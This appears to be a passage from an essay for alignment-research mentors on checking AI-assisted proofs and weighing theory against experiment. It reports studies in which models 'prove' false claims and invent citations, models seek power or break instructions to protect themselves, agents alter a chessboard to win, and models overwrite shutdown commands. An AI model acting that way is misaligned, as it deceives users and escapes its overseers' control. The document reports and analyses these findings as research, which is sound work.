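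Later that day, an agent realized that it had passed another lemma by wrongly cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation. The same kind of cancelling fails on a 12-hour clock, where 1 and 7 are different hours but both double to 2. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to write one. The smallest case of a mentee's own statement should likewise be worked out before the AI starts.

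### Asking for a proof of something false

Many mentees will ask a chatbot whether their claim is true before they formalize anything. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how models respond to false claims by altering 504 mathematics competition problems to make them plausible but false. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real. The best model, GPT-5, "proved" 29% of the false statements.

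On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't. This is a problem for research, where the mentee is likely to ask about something that nobody has solved. Special prompts and extra training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a similar test from May 2026 with 87 false statements based on recent research papers. A model passed if it recognized that a statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 claimed a proof about 28% of the time, GPT-5.4 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84% and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95%. Newer models may do better, but models of similar age differed so much that a mentor should ask which one the mentee used.

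One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) is about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network. It asks for a proof that two properties are equivalent, although one doesn't imply the other. Several models made up facts about networks to complete the proof. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified the statement as false, but then offered a proof of a different false statement. On another problem, a model derived everything needed to refute the claim but still concluded that the claim was correct.

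Models also invent sources. *QED* (2026) found errors in a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, such as citing a paper for a theorem it didn't contain. Lean prevents this problem because a proof can use a lemma only if the lemma exists and its conditions hold.

Models can still be very useful for research mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, a test that mathematicians built from research problems, the best model got six or seven out of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. But it is hard to tell which answers are right. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how models in the first round wrote long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong in substance instead of indicating that they were stuck.

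A mentee can get less biased answers from a model by asking it to prove or refute a claim without revealing which they hope for. They can also ask for a proof of the claim in one conversation and a proof of its negation in another. If the model produces both, at least one proof is wrong.

The next step is to attack the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to read from the beginning, stop at the first faulty step and quote it. Another prompt tells it to reject a proof of something other than what was asked. It is better to use a different model from the one that wrote the proof, preferably one with a good record as a grader. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the grading of 2026 USA Math Olympiad solutions, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own work 85.7%, but the score after human review was 74.4%. GPT-5.4's grades were much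 closer to the human ones.

Finding no error is weak evidence that a proof is correct, as it was with the resampling theorem. If a result matters for the mentee's next step, they should get a Lean proof of it or recompute the extreme cases.

### What the mentee learns

The evidence on whether students who get proofs from AI learn less is mostly anecdotal. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) reports a conversation in a research lab about students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why or spot errors. There was no comparison group.

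The small classroom trials of Hazel Prover are more informative, although that software was not a language model. Students did worse on the written exam when the software worked out the steps for them.

The loss could be larger in alignment theory because feedback there often comes from failed attempts. The mentee who tried to prove that agents resist shutdown discovered a missing premise when the proof failed. The mentee might not have noticed that premise if an AI system had added it and finished the proof.

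Miranda argues that the mentee now has less to understand, because Lean checks the long proof and the mentee needs to grasp only the statement, definitions and assumptions. That is a reasonable standard for trusting a theorem, but a mentee also has to come up with the next idea, which is easier if they know why the proof works. But a mentee who gets a counterexample in minutes instead of weeks can test many more ideas during a ten-week fellowship. To find out which effect is stronger, the mentor can choose an assumption, ask what goes wrong without it, and have the mentee answer at the whiteboard without looking at the AI's proof.

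### Dividing the work

The mentee should come up with the first concrete example, list the clear cases and work out the smallest one without AI. They should also write the definitions and the formal statement, because these record what the mentee means. They should then spend an afternoon or so trying to prove the statement and note exactly where they get stuck. If an AI system later fills the gap with a new assumption, the mentee will recognize it and can ask whether it is true of the systems they care about.

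The mentee can then have an AI agent search for counterexamples, both to the full theorem and to versions with one assumption removed. The agent can also prove routine lemmas, write the Lean proof and repair proofs after someone changes a constant. It should not be able to edit the target file. If it reports that the theorem is unprovable as written, the mentee should ask for a specific case in which the theorem fails and check that case by hand.

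A literature search is another good task for AI, as long as the mentee opens the papers it cites. The search is useful because a correct proof may not be new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a mathematician describes an AI-written result in group theory that was less original than it first appeared because it combined ideas from earlier papers.

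The mentor can skip most of the Lean code but has to read the mentee's short article, the target file and every definition the main theorem depends on. They should do this before the agents start, since people are reluctant to question a statement once it has a verified proof. A mentor who can't read Lean can ask someone who can, or have a model that hasn't seen the article translate the target file back into ordinary mathematics and then compare the translation with the article themselves.

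When the proof arrives, the mentor should look at the list of axioms, any assumptions the agent added, and the example that satisfies all the assumptions together. For most fellowship projects this should come to a few pages. The bridge premises won't be in any of these files, so the mentor has to ask for them separately.

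## How far these checks can replace experiments

These checks can reveal only some kinds of mistakes. A mentee can have consistent assumptions, a faithful formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts, and still be wrong about AI systems.

| Kind of error | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Every action has a safer alternative | An example that meets all the assumptions at once |
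| Hidden assumption | An agent that stays on can still switch itself off later | A proof attempt, on paper or in Lean |
| False lemma | Resampling never makes an error more than nine times larger | Very small or extreme cases, or Lean |
| Wrong definition | A score that changes when every action's value rises by 90 | Clear cases, several applications, sanity-check lemmas |
| Irrelevant model | An off-switch game with only one round | No internal check |
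| Wrong belief about real systems | Training by reward steadily makes a model seek more power | No internal check |

Checks on definitions are less reliable than checks on proofs, because the mentee compares the definition with their own list of clear cases. If the list is wrong, a definition that fits it will be wrong too.

Internal checks can also help a little with an irrelevant model. Adding rounds to the off-switch game showed that the number of rounds matters, but not how many chances to act a real system will have or whether it takes later chances into account.

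*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the belief about training by reward, which sounds plausible because power is useful for many goals. It used copies of the language model OLMo-3 saved at different points in training. When the model had learned only from example answers, it showed behaviour such as acquiring resources or resisting oversight 25.0% of the time. During a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify, the rate rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version, the rate was 35.5% after learning from examples and 22.4% at the end. A mentee could know the power-seeking theorems well and still not expect the rate to rise and then fall.

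### Altair and his critics

Altair doesn't think experiments would help with his questions. In *Agent foundations* he compares the questions to mathematical conjectures, which are already true or false given the axioms, even if nobody has worked out which. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but Altair thinks AI researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what will happen, such as what fraction of AI systems will seek power. He believes he has learned enough about agents from decades of ordinary life and long discussions with other researchers.

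Altair's main example is Alan Turing's theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal about computers without building any. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory without knowing about transistors. He doubts that Archimedes could have, because nothing in Archimedes's life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine.

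An anonymous reader replied that even if powerful agents don't exist yet, humans and language models do, and anyone can test language models cheaply. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the reader saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. The reader also thought researchers would need observations to find out how far a particular model behaves like an agent.

The same reader considered Turing a misleading example, because people remember the small fraction of mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition.

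Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the few successes of pure thought have been valuable enough to make up for many failures. Their examples included information theory, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be a kind of crystal without a repeating pattern. The first reader replied that a failed experiment at least rules something out, while a theorist who never tests a theory can go on proving theorems about it forever.

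This complaint is too strong, because mathematical counterexamples also rule things out. One refuted the theorem that Wentworth and Lorell had planned to base most of their work on. But the complaint is fair when the model is irrelevant, because nothing in the mathematics will stop the theorist from continuing. It is also easy to prove things about simple models, so the work may seem to be going well.

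Altair replied that the reader had exaggerated his position. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years, he had no such theory to test. When someone else compared agent foundations to string theory, he replied that he wants to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

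This narrows the disagreement considerably. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that current models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, because a theory of agency can predict much about those models only if they show some of that phenomenon.

One commenter described a prediction of this kind that an experiment had apparently already confirmed. He had expected language models, with no extra training, to be reasonably good at continuing the output of randomly chosen programs. The idea comes from the same theory of ideal prediction as AIXI, though he called the connection very loose.

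### How much of the work is theory

Christiano also starts with pen and paper, mainly because it is fast. In *My research methodology* he expects applied work to outweigh theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if theorists find a very good algorithm. They might prove that safe training costs only a limited amount more than ordinary training, but someone would still have to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. He doesn't expect a proof of safety either. At best there would be convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to describe how the algorithm could fail, and experiments could still reveal something nobody had imagined. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted both kinds of work to happen at the same time.

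Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on the vault puzzle with Christiano and Xu, puts even more weight on experiments. In 2022 she predicted that experiments would make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover, and would deserve most of the credit. She was sceptical of most theoretical research apart from the Alignment Research Center's, and disclosed that she was married to its founder. She also thought much experimental work was less useful than it could be, because the people doing it often focused on problems she didn't consider central.

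A critic replied that recent experimental work had made AI more capable without solving any alignment problems, and that theorists had discovered the alignment problem. Cotra agreed that the early theorists had made a big impact by drawing attention to the problem, but doubted that this would earn them a very large share of the final credit. She compared them to a founder who ends up owning about 10% of a large company. She thought later mathematical work, including logical induction, was much less valuable than the early arguments for taking the problem seriously. She also thought an experimental paper could be valuable without teaching its readers much, if it gave researchers practice with a technique they would need later, such as having AI systems criticize each other's work.

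Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues from the history of whole fields that each point in an argument has many possible next steps and that small mistakes accumulate. Without new evidence, people can't tell who has gone wrong, and even a field of clever people splits into schools that argue for decades. Millidge tentatively suggests that this has happened in high-energy physics, where there are excellent mathematicians but new experimental evidence is very hard to get.

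Formal proof removes part of this problem. If Lean checks every step, only the premises and definitions can be wrong. But rival schools could still adopt different premises, and each could build its own library of verified theorems.

Millidge wants researchers to deliberately create deception and other dangerous behaviour in models too weak to do harm, then study it. He also wants them to keep doing theory, because they will need it to apply what they learn from weak systems to stronger ones.

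Shimi compares alignment research to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Researchers can study similar diseases, but they also have to argue that the results will carry over. He therefore thinks experiments provide somewhat weaker evidence than usual. In his view, alignment researchers should use every method available and explain how each one is supposed to produce knowledge.

One of his examples from theoretical computer science is the simplex method, which solves a common type of planning problem quickly in practice but is extremely slow on a few contrived inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference by showing that the method is fast on average after small random changes to any input, so the inputs close to a slow one are mostly fast.

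Shimi thinks the power-seeking theorems describe a similar landscape. The spikes are goals that give an agent no reason to seek power, and developers who narrowly miss one will land on the plain, among goals that do. The argument could fail if developers are aiming at the spikes and hitting them. The theorems describe only the landscape, so a mentee can't use them to find out whether that is happening.

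### Testing the historical examples

Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper was about whether a mechanical procedure can decide which logical statements are provable, a problem in pure mathematics. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident about the history.

Turing did have examples to study, though. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, and Turing analysed what such a person does with pencil and paper. He also had good evidence that he had found the right concept, because Alonzo Church had started from a very different approach and their definitions covered exactly the same functions. Definitions of an agent haven't converged like this.

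Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the early universe, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactor and bomb mostly worked at the first attempt. But cosmologists can make observations with telescopes, and the discovery of the cosmic background radiation in the 1960s largely settled a long dispute about whether the universe had a hot, dense beginning. Nuclear physicists also had measurements to work from, since Enrico Fermi's team built and measured a series of smaller piles before starting the first reactor in 1942.

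Nuclear physicists also made at least one serious mistake that better mathematics would not have prevented. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 assumed that the more common type of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

Millidge's main example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built one in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits on such engines. Theory sometimes comes first, as it did with radio waves, but James Clerk Maxwell based that theory on decades of experiments with electricity. Millidge notes that for alignment researchers, even a fifty-year gap between building powerful systems and understanding them would be too long.

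Both sides can cite the theory of evolution. People had known for thousands of years that children resemble their parents and that some animals leave more offspring than others. Millidge thinks the long wait for Charles Darwin shows how bad people are at drawing conclusions from what they already know. But much of the answer was already in common knowledge, which is what Altair believes about agents. Observation also helped Darwin, who set out on the *Beagle* believing that species were fixed and changed his mind after years of seeing and collecting specimens.

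The anonymous reader also quoted an old online exchange about an imaginary dispute. One group is sure that planets move in circles, and another is sure that no simple rule describes their motion. The people who eventually found the rule had more in common with the first group. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the first group's attitude works for planets but would do badly with questions such as what makes people happy. He now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

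The story leaves out that Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model of Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by about a quarter of the moon's apparent width, and he trusted Brahe. Theorists in these examples often did useful work for years without an experiment, but outside mathematics they usually had observations that could correct them.

### Which research people can evaluate

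The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), groups research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives harmful answers. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, experiments or formal methods help people find mistakes. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophers have long done this and still disagree about most of their main questions. Carlsmith wouldn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because people could test its predictions.

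He does count the vault puzzle and logical induction. Mathematicians can check the theorems about logical induction, but the theorems can't settle whether it is a good account of reasoning about mathematics, or whether it will help anyone build a safe AI. A mentor who asks for a formal statement makes part of the mentee's work much easier to judge, but the choice of definition remains almost as hard to judge as before.

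Carlsmith expects research to be easier to automate when people can evaluate it, because they can then train AI systems on the evaluations or improve them by trial and error. Recent results support this. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception. The best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. AI systems have also become good at formal proof, where a program can check every attempt. In both cases, the AI systems could find out whether they had succeeded without anyone settling a philosophical argument.

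If AI systems can do most experimental research, Carlsmith would use them to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, he suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and testing whether people who miss them on their own can find them with an AI's help. Mentors could similarly hide a false assumption in a short argument and ask the mentee to find it.

Carlsmith also answers the objection that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would take over the world if it could. He agrees, but points out that before you hand someone called Bob a butcher's knife, your experience with him can make you confident that he won't stab you. You can trust that experience partly because Bob is like other people and probably isn't pretending, whereas an AI might behave well only while researchers are watching. Carlsmith accepts that this is a crucial problem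 and thinks experiments can help with it, but he assumes that making superintelligence safe will still take a lot of conceptual research.

### Are present models relevant cases?

Experiments since Altair's post of August 2025 have found weak signs of power-seeking in current models. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave several leading models system administration tasks and found power-seeking in 1.82% of the tasks. Correcting for the AI judge's errors lowered the rate, but 40 cases remained. The test easily detected power-seeking when the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rate probably isn't due to the test failing to detect it.

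*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would break instructions in ways that could be useful to them, such as protecting themselves. The experiment varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the model, how clear the instructions were, and whether the model could finish the task honestly. Over 1,680 trials, most models broke instructions in this way occasionally, but two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. These differences between models and tasks are hard to derive from a general theory of agents.

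Someone who agrees with Altair could answer that a model seeking power in one task out of fifty is not the powerful agent he has in mind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which separates consistent errors (bias) from inconsistent ones (variance), offers some support. In one experiment, larger models had much less bias on long sequences but only slightly less variance, so inconsistent errors made up a larger share of their remaining errors. One would not expect this from a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

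This result is also awkward for Altair if more capable systems don't automatically become more consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* also includes a survey in which people rated smarter animals, AI models and organizations as less coherent, but this is more evidence of what people think than of how coherent the systems are.

Experiments can mislead people as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers sometimes read too much into striking anecdotes. It describes an experiment in which AI agents sometimes altered the chessboard when playing a very strong program, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. Counting these as power-seeking requires a definition of power-seeking, and a wrong definition can make a result misleading, whether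 it comes from an experiment or a theorem.

Experimenters also need bridge premises to apply results from today's models to later ones. Alparslan and colleagues found that the rate of such behaviour had nearly doubled after 200 training steps but was less than half its starting level by the end, so their conclusion would have depended on when they measured it.

Present models seem relevant to claims about what current training methods tend to produce, but they are much less informative about what a far more capable system would do with options that no present system has.

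### Is there a formal concept of agency to find?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first deciding where the system ends, which variables count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. If a person uses a stick to feel their way, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

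Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They haven't defined it mathematically, and their argument is philosophical.

Even if agency depends on a reference frame, an exact theory of it may still be possible. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage but not relative to the track, and physicists can convert one description into the other. A definition of agency could likewise take a reference frame as an input, but nobody has a comparable rule for converting between frames. If researchers choose the frame that best predicts a system's behaviour, they also need to observe that behaviour.

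Richens and colleagues proved a general theorem about world models without settling what an agent is. The theorem requires only that a system does well enough at a range of goals, whatever its architecture or training. It doesn't assume rationality conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which Richens and colleagues note current agents don't satisfy. In effect, it fixes the frame in advance by specifying the states, actions and goals. David Abel and Jonathan Richens worked on both, so they presumably see no conflict between the two papers.

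Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the claim that power is useful for most goals and found some truth in it. But without information about an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. If a warehouse robot can take either the keys to the loading bay or the password to the stock system, which is more useful depends on its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A robot that could control the whole warehouse would get both the keys and the password.

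So far, theorists have had more success with limited concepts, such as competence at a specified set of goals, than with a single definition that separates agents from everything else. This is encouraging for mentees who can choose a narrow problem, but it gives less support to the hope that agency can be defined as neatly as computation.

### When to send a mentee to an experiment

Before suggesting an experiment, the mentor can ask what the mentee expects to happen and what they would change if something else happened. If no result would affect a definition, a premise or the choice of the next theorem, the experiment isn't worth doing. Altair suspects that any experiment he ran now would change none of these and would just tick a box on a form.

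An experiment is most useful when an argument depends on a premise linking a formal result to existing systems. Suppose a mentee uses the off-switch theorem to explain why a language model asks a supervisor before placing large orders for a warehouse. The explanation assumes that the model compares the benefit of the supervisor's advice with the harm from the supervisor's mistakes.

The mentee could give the model the earlier two-payoff case, where an order has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 5. They could tell the model that its supervisor gives the wrong answer 1%, 5% or 20% of the time, change nothing else, and count how often it asks the supervisor. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff should stop asking when the error rate passes about 5.3%. If the model asks equally often at all three rates, the theorem doesn't explain its behaviour. If it asks less often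 as the error rate rises, the result gives some support to the premise, but only in this setting.

The mentee should count orders and requests in the log instead of asking the model why it acted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also scored changes in the computer environment, and used the models' traces only to audit the results.

If an argument depends on the size of a number that theory leaves open, the mentee should also measure that number. Christiano's argument, for example, depends on the cost of safe training. If a definition is supposed to apply to existing systems, the mentee can write down how it classifies several models and what that implies about their behaviour, then test those predictions.

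Internal checks should usually come first because they take less work. If the assumptions contradict each other, or nobody can say what would count as a model resisting shutdown, the mentee won't know how to interpret an experiment's results. Some researchers also worry that people who want quick feedback choose questions that are easy to measure, or define their ideas too soon. Michael Faraday is an encouraging exception, because he experimented constantly and still found new questions.

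Someone else may already have done the experiment. For example, a mentee planning to spend a month trying to prove that training by reward always increases power-seeking could save most of that time by reading about OLMo-3 first.
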